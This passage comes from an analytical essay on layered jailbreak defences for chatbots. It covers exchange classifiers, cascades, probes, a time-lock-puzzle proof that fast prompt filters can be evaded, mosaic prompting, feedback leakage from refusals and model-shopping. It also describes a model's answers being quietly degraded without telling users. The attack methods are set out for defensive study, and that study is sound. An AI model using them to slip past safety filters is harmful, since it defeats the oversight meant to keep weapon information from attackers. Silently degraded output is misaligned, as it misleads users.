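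A filter's stage still matters because it determines what the filter can read. But an output filter loses much of its advantage once the model disguises its answer, even though its stage hasn't changed. Two filters at the same stage can also each stop attacks that the other misses, as smoke and a radio jammer do on a tank.

This changes the advice that follows from the analogy. A developer with one input classifier might gain more from adding a probe at the same stage than from adding an output classifier trained on the same rules and examples. A direct test would run one classifier on both prompts and answers, run two different kinds of classifier on the same text, and compare *c* for the two pairs. Yang's results and Anthropic's suggest that evidence is the more important factor, but they don't include that comparison.

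### Seven safeguards against an attacker who adapts

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much safeguards' failures overlap under attack. They protected two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, with seven safeguards, including two activation probes, a filter for improbable text and a guard model that classifies both prompts and answers. An automated attacker searched for prompts that would get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard.

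On Vicuna, the correlations between safeguards are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because no pair was clearly more correlated than repeated runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards. Those runs correlated at 0.62 on average. Excluding the guard model, which stopped nearly everything, the correlation between any two safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65, meaning that largely the same requests got through both.

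Most of the overlap came from the model itself, which answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described the same kind of difference in difficulty. It also makes Anthropic's success rates harder to interpret, because an attack in that comparison had to get past the classifiers and also get a detailed answer from the model.

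These correlations compare results on the same requests, but the attacker wrote a different prompt for each safeguard, so a prompt that got past the first might have failed against the second. Only an attack on all the safeguards together shows what a user could achieve. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked combinations directly, more attacks got through than they had estimated from the separate results, in every comparison precise enough to judge. All seven safeguards together also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an estimate of 60%.

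Which safeguards worked depended heavily on the attacker's method. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a string of near-gibberish, but none of the 100 prompts built from fluent sentences. One of the probes blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, but none of the fluent prompts. The guard model cut the success rate of the fluent attack from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, still succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search effort.

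The failure of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe is limited evidence about Anthropic's. Their probe reads a single layer, while Anthropic's reads every layer of a much more capable model. Their attacker could also check each candidate prompt against the probe, which Anthropic's red-teamers could not do. But the result shows why a low correlation on a stored set of attacks gives limited protection. If an attacker can keep searching, protection depends on the largest value of *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) they can find, which is the chance that their best attack succeeds.

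## Judging the answer together with the prompt

A filter that checks only the answer can miss code words defined in the prompt. For example, Anthropic reports that testers got the chatbot to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings". The company responded with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. This design directly challenges premise 5, because a single filter replaces the pair of input and output filters.

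### Reading on after the prompt

The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone and can block it, as an input classifier would. If the prompt passes, the chatbot starts to write its answer, and the classifier scores each small batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. The system stops the answer if the score gets too high. The classifier stores its calculations on earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess a long prompt for every batch.

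Cunningham and colleagues let their ordinary input classifier keep reading past the end of the prompt and into the answer, without training a new model, and it worked well. One likely reason is that the classifier had already learned to block ciphers. The chatbot often reassembles a scattered request at the start of its answer, sometimes in an odd format that the attacker has asked for, such as brackets between the letters, and the result looks like a cipher. Coded answers are also harder to get past a filter that has read the prompt, because the prompt contains the key to the code.

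### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack drew answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the separate filters (18.7 per million) and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (8.8 per million). The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the two separate filters.

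It achieved the lower rate without blocking more harmless users. The researchers set the thresholds to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries, about half as many as the separate filters.

Fifteen vulnerabilities are few, however, and chance could easily produce a split like this one. Let *s* be the exchange classifier's share of all the queries, which is 226/921, or about 25%. If the two systems were equally strong, each vulnerability would have had a 25% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, for an expected total of 3.7. The probability of two or fewer is:

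(1 − *s*)¹⁵ + 15*s*(1 − *s*)¹⁴ + 105*s*²(1 − *s*)¹³ ≈ 0.25

So if the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. This probability is the one-sided p-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they discount chance. The 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's true rate of vulnerabilities is very wide, from about a twentieth of the pair's rate to twice that rate.

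Even this calculation may be generous, because it assumes red-teamers found the vulnerabilities independently. One skilled person who found a weakness could have submitted several attacks based on it.

The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate filters and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that a system's resistance depends mostly on its classifiers. The difference in classifier size is a more serious problem. Anthropic built the exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 but used a smaller model for the separate output classifier, which is why the exchange system needed more computing. A larger model might have caught more attacks even without seeing the prompt. The paper doesn't test an output-only classifier of the same size, which would have settled this.

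Red-teamers also reported needing more time to beat the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. But red-teamers estimated these times themselves, and one attack is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

The logical argument for the exchange classifier is stronger than the evidence from these results. Attackers exploited the output filter's lack of access to the prompt, so judging the prompt and answer together should help, though the counts are not enough to estimate by how much.

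### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

An exchange classifier uses as much computing on a request for a pasta recipe as on one for a nerve agent. To reduce this computing, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks all the traffic, and one about three times its size checks only the roughly 10% of traffic that the small one flags. Only the larger classifier can refuse. A false alarm by the small one therefore uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user, so developers can set its flagging threshold very low.

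If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the cascade needed less than a fifth of the computing of the single exchange classifier.

Although a cascade has two filters, it isn't defence in depth. With separate input and output filters, either one can stop an attack, so the attacker has to beat both. In a cascade, both classifiers must raise the alarm before the system refuses, so the attacker has to beat only one. Let *m* be the share of attacks that the small classifier fails to flag, and *d* the share of flagged attacks that the larger one lets through. The cascade then misses:

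*m* + (1 − *m*)*d*

If *m* is 2% and *d* is 10%, the cascade misses 11.8% of attacks. The small classifier makes the larger one practical to run, but the cascade misses slightly more attacks than the larger one would alone.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. The probe also judges the prompt and answer together. A running average of its scores keeps one odd word from triggering it. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines their scores:

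*z* = 0.55*z*₁ + 0.45*z*₂

*z*₁ comes from the probe and *z*₂ from the classifier. Each is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe's estimate is 90% and the classifier's is 20%, the logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and the combined score is 0.58, a probability of about 64%. A strong estimate from either one can therefore outweigh a weaker opposing estimate from the other.

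Anthropic ran this system in the background on Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 to see what it would refuse. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have led to a refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers.

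| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing, relative to separate filters | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

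Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions. One vulnerability is too little data to establish that this system is stronger than the others. The 95% confidence interval for its true vulnerability rate runs from about 0.1 to 28 per million queries, which includes the separate filters' rate of 18.7.

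Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and lowers the one-sided p-value against the separate filters to 0.045. But the later systems also had newer classifiers, and Anthropic changed the test for them by replacing four of the eight questions, changing the rewards and giving red-teamers sample questions with grading rubrics. The pooled figure is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's filters improved than that they improved because they judged the prompt and answer together.

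Whether a universal jailbreak is found also depends on who is looking. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't concern the production system, but that system's good record also comes from a bounty programme.

### The case for keeping an output-only filter

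Cunningham and colleagues write that an exchange classifier could work alongside an output-only classifier as defence in depth, but they chose the simpler design of an exchange classifier alone and did not test the combination. Their results suggest that one exchange classifier can replace separate input and output classifiers, but don't show how much adding an output-only classifier would help.

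An output-only classifier may help against misleading prompts. The attacker writes the prompt and can fill it with misleading context, such as a claim that the conversation is a safety exercise. That context might lower the score from an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and answer together, but an output-only classifier doesn't receive it. In OpenAI's fireworks example, an output-only filter would have had the same reason to block the details however the user had worded the request. However, the missing prompt also makes an output-only classifier weaker against codes.

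The value of adding an output-only classifier depends on *c*, which here is the share of attacks missed by the exchange classifier that the output-only classifier would also miss. *c* should be close to 100% for answers in a code that only the prompt explains, but it may be much lower for plainly written answers to misleading prompts. Anthropic could estimate *c* by running an output-only classifier on attacks that got past the exchange classifier. A fair test would also use the same amount of computing for a larger exchange classifier and compare the gains.

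A second filter could also protect against software faults like the one in the prototype's test, if it ran on separate software. When a fault disconnects the only classifier, the only defence left is the model's own training.

### Limits on filters outside the model

Companies usually make a filter much smaller than the model it guards, to save money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

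The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The attacker chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. For a number *r*, the solution is the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Someone who knows *n* but not *p* and *q* has to start with *r* and do *t* squarings in a row. Using more computers doesn't help, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one.

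The attacker knows *p* and *q*, so they can take a shortcut by replacing 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver needs ten squarings. The attacker divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and finds the solution directly as 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use numbers far too large for anyone to find *p* and *q* from *n*.

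The attack then has four steps.

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits.
2. A small language model writes an innocent prompt. Such a model normally chooses its words partly at random, but the attacker uses the digits from step 1 to make those choices.
3. The guarded model works out which digits produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
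4. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from any other innocent one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the digits, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also needs a model that carries out step 3, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Scattered requests are a crude version of the same idea, since the chatbot reassembles what a weaker filter misses.

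This result applies only to filters on the prompt. If the model answers the hidden request in plain language, a filter that reads the answer can still catch it, which is a reason to check outputs in some form.

Another of their theorems covers output filters, including exchange classifiers, because the filter may read both the prompt and the answer. It holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it assumes a malicious model and a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. A weapon recipe in plain language is much easier to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on the filters that Anthropic tested.

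Filters that rewrite prompts, the closest equivalent to jamming, have a similar limit. Some watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as a particular model's work, can survive editing. Ball and colleagues show that a harmful request hidden in a similar way can survive a filter's rewriting.

The theorems don't cover activation probes, which read the model's internal state. In the attack above, the model has to decrypt the request before answering it, so signs of the request might appear in the activations, and a probe might detect them.

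Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that filtering outputs by meaning is impossible in general because a model can follow instructions to disguise its outputs. They show that the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no program can judge every case correctly. A filter can still block whatever it can't interpret, as Anthropic's classifiers do with ciphers, but this creates false positives. It also doesn't stop what the paper calls mosaic prompting, in which an attacker combines several permissible answers into a forbidden one. An exchange classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't detect the combination if the answers come from separate conversations.

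### The filters in use in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it explained that it uses a cascade to scan the messages in a conversation. Fast classifiers decide whether the content concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If so, a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's list of threats, assesses the generated response and can block it. OpenAI warns in its technical report on a similar model, gpt-oss-safeguard, that such models can need a lot of time and computing. It therefore makes sense to use them only on content that the classifiers escalate. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage detects a topic, whereas theirs looks for jailbreak attempts.

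For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has activation classifiers that can pause an answer when the model seems about to write something harmful. A separate check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. This reduces the risk of stopping too late without making every user wait. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors examine, which may help against mosaic prompting within one account. An attacker could still spread the questions over several accounts.

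Anthropic explained in August 2026 that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. It is unclear from this description whether one classifier reads the prompt and the output together, as in the system for Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newer Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, but has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone.

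When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a query at launch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That upper limit is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate for Sonnet 4.5, although one session can contain many exchanges and the safeguards cover different subjects. The rate was high partly because Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

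Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the jailbreak that led the US government to impose export controls on the model in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These models' resistance to attack therefore comes from accepting more false positives as well as from better classifiers.

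In a recent test of GPT-6.2 Astra, one safeguard made up for a weakness in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with OpenAI's biology classifiers off, rarely refused the tasks in a biology benchmark on evading screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

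The classifiers therefore covered a gap in the model's own refusals. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The SecureBio result is the kind of benefit that such a policy aims for, though it was shown only on a fixed benchmark.

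## What a blocked attacker learns and does next

A fixed benchmark gives every system the same requests, but a real attacker who is refused can reword the request and try again. The refusal may reveal information that helps them choose the new wording. Hiding this information is the closest counterpart in AI defence to blinding a missile, because it deprives the attacker of guidance but leaves the model able to write the harmful answer. This can be done at the input or the output, since a defence's position doesn't determine its function.

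### Trying, observing and adjusting

An attacker sends a prompt, reads the reply, revises the prompt and sends it again. How fast this works depends on how much each reply reveals. Suppose someone has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000. If every failed guess gets the reply "wrong", they will need about 500 guesses on average. If the reply is "too high" or "too low", ten guesses are always enough, because each guess can halve the remaining range.

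An attacker can learn more from a chatbot's refusal than that the attempt failed. They can see the refusal's wording, how long it took and how much of an answer appeared before the system stopped it. A vague but relevant answer also suggests that the attacker is close to succeeding. Success is harder to hide than failure, because a successful attacker receives the harmful answer they wanted.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static attacks, whose prompts don't depend on the target's replies, from dynamic attacks, which search for a prompt that works against a particular model. Dynamic attacks cost far more because each needs many queries, but they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. Companies with strong filters may therefore gain the most from denying attackers feedback.

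### Refusals that look alike

A uniform refusal hides which safeguard acted only if it also takes the same time to arrive whichever one acted. Otherwise an attacker can tell from the timing, because an input filter can refuse before the model has written anything, while an output filter acts later.

The best evidence comes from *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It reports that attacks on a layered defence succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could see which layer had blocked a request, and 33% when the attacker reused an attack from another system. The paper recommends that developers give all rejections the same format and response time, and keep their filter models strictly separate from publicly available ones.

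The gap between 71% and 33% reflects more than the loss of feedback, because an attack that suits one system would be less effective on another even if the attacker could see every detail of both. FAR.AI also built its defences from open models that were probably much smaller than commercial ones, although it allowed a false-positive rate of 15%, far more than a real product could tolerate. Still, a third of the transferred attacks worked without any feedback from the target, so uniform refusals can't be the main defence.

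Anthropic and OpenAI tell blocked users a lot. The table draws on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and its developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, and on OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* and one of its help pages.

| Product | What a blocked user sees | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in Anthropic's apps | A notice of the switch to an Opus model, whose name appears on the answer | Edit the message and switch back |
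| Claude models, through the programming interface | The policy category and a short explanation | Rephrase, or retry on another Claude model |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | A notice of extra checks, then "This content can't be shown" | Narrow the request and try again |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, through the programming interface | An error code for the cybersecurity policy | Contact support about a mistaken loss of access |

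Anthropic's guide also lists separate formats for a classifier's refusal, a failed input check and the model's own refusal. This is close to the opposite of what McKenzie and colleagues advise, but the company has a reason, since developers who build products on Claude need their software to respond differently in each case.

Honest users need feedback too. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user can trigger one with text they never typed, and a uniform refusal wouldn't tell them why. When OpenAI flagged a GPT-5.5 chat for possible cybersecurity risk, it told the user to try rephrasing if the flag seemed wrong. That is sensible advice for someone whose question was wrongly flagged, but attackers get it too.

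Such misreadings are common in some professions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates on leading models. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company offers to vetted defenders, completed 95%. Vetting could ease the conflict over feedback, because a company could explain refusals in detail to people it has verified and give everybody else the same short refusal.

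Even a perfectly uniform refusal can reveal something about the material itself. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes how security teams can treat a model's guardrails as a sign of issues they should act on. CrowdStrike sells security services and writes for defenders, but an attacker could presumably draw the same inference.

### Hidden scores and hidden reasoning

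A filter calculates a score, but the user normally learns only whether the system blocked the text. Suppose a change of wording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.91 and the threshold for blocking is 0.90. The attacker sees two identical refusals, but with the scores would have known that the change almost worked. Hiding the scores inconveniences ordinary users little. NIST lists a related measure, hiding the model's probabilities for each token. This causes somewhat more inconvenience, because some developers use those probabilities to judge how confident a model is.

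Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. That text could show an attacker how the model interpreted the request and which details made it less likely to comply. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract this reasoning without switching to another model. Anthropic does this to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's outputs, so any obstacle to jailbreakers is a side benefit. Users can still ask Claude to explain its reasoning, but they can't check the explanation against the original.

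The company can read the model's reasoning even if the user can't. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring it, because it may reveal that the model is complying with a harmful request even when the visible answer is in code. Attackers disguise answers by giving the model instructions about style, which the hidden reasoning needn't follow. Hiding the reasoning from the user is like using smoke that blocks the enemy's view but not the tank's own, which real smoke rarely does.

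None of this is direct evidence that hiding scores stops attackers. The most thorough tests of a hidden signal come from a different field, image classification.

### How attackers got round a hidden gradient

An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. With a copy of the classifier, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A common attack repeats this step:

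*x*′ = *x* + *η* · sign(∇*L*(*x*))

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *L* is the classifier's error on the true label, and *η* is a small number. The attacker changes each pixel's value slightly in whichever direction increases the error, and keeps the total change to any pixel within a limit, often 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of 256 brightness levels.

Many researchers responded with defences that left attackers without a useful gradient, an effect known as gradient masking. The attacks stalled, and the classifiers looked robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and they defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. Under the new attacks, classifiers protected by one of the six defences alone had between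 0% and 9% accuracy.

They did this by finding substitutes for the missing signal. Some defences ran each picture through a cleaning step *g* before the classifier *f*. The cleaning step had no usable gradient, but it also barely changed the picture, so the attacker could treat it as if it did nothing when calculating the direction to move:

∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*(*z*), where *z* = *g*(*x*)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for the attacker to follow. Other defences altered the picture at random, so the gradient differed each time, and the attacker averaged it over many random draws. In a third group, a long chain of calculations made the gradient vanish or grow too large to use, so the attacker rewrote the problem using other variables that avoided the chain.

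Adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient from the attacker, held up better. It trains the classifier to label attacked pictures correctly. On a standard set of small pictures, one version kept 47% accuracy against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, even when attackers used the true gradient. The method was hard to apply to very large image collections and gave limited protection against other kinds of change.

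Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking. One is that attacks that ignore the gradient do better than attacks that use it, which should not happen if the gradient is informative. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that it is hard to tell whether a defence has made a classifier more accurate under attack or has only made successful attacks harder to find. Researchers began to treat the five signs as a complete test, but in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that the signs don't identify every case of masking in defences that add random noise to the network.

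These attackers held a copy of the classifier and could use it to work out how to adjust their attacks. They were like a missile with its own seeker, which has no guidance link for the defender to cut. Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot usually has no copy and must send every prompt to the company's servers. But an attacker can prepare on a similar system and then attack the real one, as in FAR.AI's 33% result. The advice to keep filters separate from public models is meant to deny attackers anything to practise on.

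The difference between fixing a weakness and hiding it also matters less for a chatbot. Somebody with a copy of an image classifier can search for weaknesses in private for as long as they like, so making the search harder gives little lasting protection. When a chatbot runs on a company's servers, each attempt costs money and leaves a record. A weakness that takes 100,000 attempts to find may be tolerable if the company acts against people who make that many.

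### Limits on repeated attempts, and bans

A limit on attempts doesn't hide anything in a particular reply, but it reduces how many replies the attacker can learn from. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the company closes an account after *b* blocked attempts. The probability that one account is enough is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵇ

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *b* at 20, the probability is about 2%, so an attacker would need about 50 accounts on average. If informative refusals help the attacker raise *p* to one in 100, the probability rises to 18%, and five or six accounts will usually be enough. Hiding feedback and limiting attempts therefore make each other more effective, unlike two filters with the same weaknesses.

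OpenAI applies limits in stages. If an account using GPT-5.6 Sol or the related model Terra sends many requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all of the account's requests, whatever their subject. These checks slow the answers down. With its specialised cyber models, OpenAI may suspend access. If a business gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one employee or customer.

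Anthropic also makes repeated attempts more expensive by charging for some requests that it refuses before the model writes anything, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest in September 2026. An honest user who triggers one of those filters by mistake is also charged.

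Neither company's help pages give figures on how many attackers these measures stop. The evidence that attackers need time is better. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every leading model it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A company has a far better chance of noticing a seven-hour attack before it succeeds.

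The defender can also learn from repeated attempts. OpenAI reproduces jailbreaks that people report, changes its safeguards and tests them again, and continues automated red-teaming after a model's release. Anthropic trained its extra classifier for Fable 5 after a report of a bypass. A missile crew also learns from a miss, but a chatbot company can change the defence for all its users within days. The company therefore has some reason to watch a suspicious account for a while before closing it, though the delay gives the attacker more attempts.

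Mistaken bans mainly affect specialists. Anthropic's first-generation filters blocked 3.4% of a sample of real chemistry conversations. At that rate, a chemist who had 200 such conversations could expect about seven blocks, enough for a strict rule to classify them as a persistent attacker. Human review can correct such mistakes, but it is slower than an automatic ban.

### Decoy answers

A decoy answer goes further than a uniform refusal because it hides the fact that the attack failed. The decoys in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* targeted automated attacks, but a human attacker may be just as easy to deceive, since someone who wants to build a weapon but has no scientific training can't check the answer. An attacker who knows that decoys exist would have to doubt every answer, including the real ones.

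No major developer is known to give false weapon recipes, but Anthropic tried something related when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company limited the quality of the model's answers to certain requests about developing advanced language models, and did not tell the user when this happened. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its other safeguards, such as those for biology, openly switched the user to a weaker model. Critics objected that users should either get what they ask for or be told that they won't.

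Anthropic soon changed the policy so that flagged requests would switch visibly to Claude Opus 4.8. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its apology in Wired for making "the wrong tradeoff". The case differs from a jailbreak defence, because many of those affected were researchers doing lawful work and the answers were weaker rather than false. Still, it suggests how users would react if they found a safety filter was giving them decoys.

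Their objection has a statistical basis. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, and a filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, the rate Anthropic measured for its production system on Sonnet 4.5. A million exchanges would contain 10 attacks, but the filter would flag 500 exchanges. Even if it caught all 10 attacks, 98% of the decoy answers would go to honest users. A mistaken refusal wastes their time, but a false answer about a drug dose or a chemical reaction could injure somebody. Shtora-1's lamps pose no comparable risk, because only the crew trying to destroy the tank relies on the missile launcher's readings.

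A company could reserve decoys for accounts that had already sent many clearly malicious requests. That would reduce the harm to honest users, but the company could simply close those accounts instead.

### Going to another model

An attacker who fails with one chatbot can take the request to another, much as the Exocets that turned away from the warships hit *Atlantic Conveyor*. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested how much chatbots differ in their resistance to jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

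The testers built prompts from 67 known techniques and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 met this standard against Grok and 18 against Gemini. An experienced red-teamer then chose another 500 combinations, of which 385 succeeded against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

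This is good evidence of a large gap, but the dollar figures are less solid. The $58 is the average FAR.AI spent per jailbreak found. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because the test produced no successes to average. If a share *q* of all possible combinations works, the probability that *N* random ones all fail is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. This falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 3/*N*, so after 1,000 failures, probably no more than one combination in 333 works. Timm and colleagues convert a bound of this kind into a dollar cost. A larger test with no successes would have given a higher figure for the same model.

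A second calculation in their report, which allows for near-duplicates and the expense of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $102 to $206 in four of the five domains. In biology, the fifth, they also found no universal jailbreak for it, so the $58 figure alone makes it look weaker there than the tests showed. The ranking of the four models was the same whichever settings they used.

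The automated grader also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified. A combination that worked on 95% of requests would therefore have scored about 73% on average, just short of the standard. Timm and colleagues think such errors don't affect the comparison between models, but the errors do make the absolute jailbreak counts too low.

The tests excluded dynamic attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each prompt in response to the last reply. This is their most important limit for the question of feedback. The $14,000 figure therefore doesn't estimate the cost of a dynamic attack, which might be much lower. The calculation also leaves out costs that a real attacker would face. It assumes they already have FAR.AI's tools, and it counts the price of queries but not the attacker's time or the accounts they might lose.

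Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists "could potentially shop around" for a model that will help. This is plausible, but they are not describing something they observed. A documented case of switching models involves honest users. According to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, security staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, met refusals while dealing with a break-in in July 2026. They moved to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and it did the job on their own computers within hours. WWT sells technology services, but its account shows how quickly a motivated user can switch.

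A blocked attacker can likewise switch to an open-weight model. This removes most of the defences described so far, because no company sees the prompts, limits the attempts or closes the account. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The attacker loses capability if the best open model is less able than the closed model that blocked the request.

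The comparison with a missile is weakest here because the attacker is a person. A diverted missile keeps searching until it hits something or runs out of fuel. A person can lose interest, settle for something less harmful or attract the attention of the police. FAR.AI describes a race between these outcomes and the attacker finding a model that will help. If, for example, each blocked attempt led to a 5% chance that the attacker gave up or got caught, about 36% of attackers would still be trying after 20 blocks and about 5% after 60. A well-defended model can therefore stop some attackers altogether, which chaff cannot do to a missile.

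This helps only against attackers who try the well-defended model first. Anyone who reads a public leaderboard can start with the weakest model. FAR.AI withheld the details of the successful jailbreaks and showed them to the companies before publication, and it argues that public comparison puts pressure on developers to improve. A person can also learn from failure and use the lesson on the next model, whereas an Exocet missile that had followed a decoy was no better at finding its second target.

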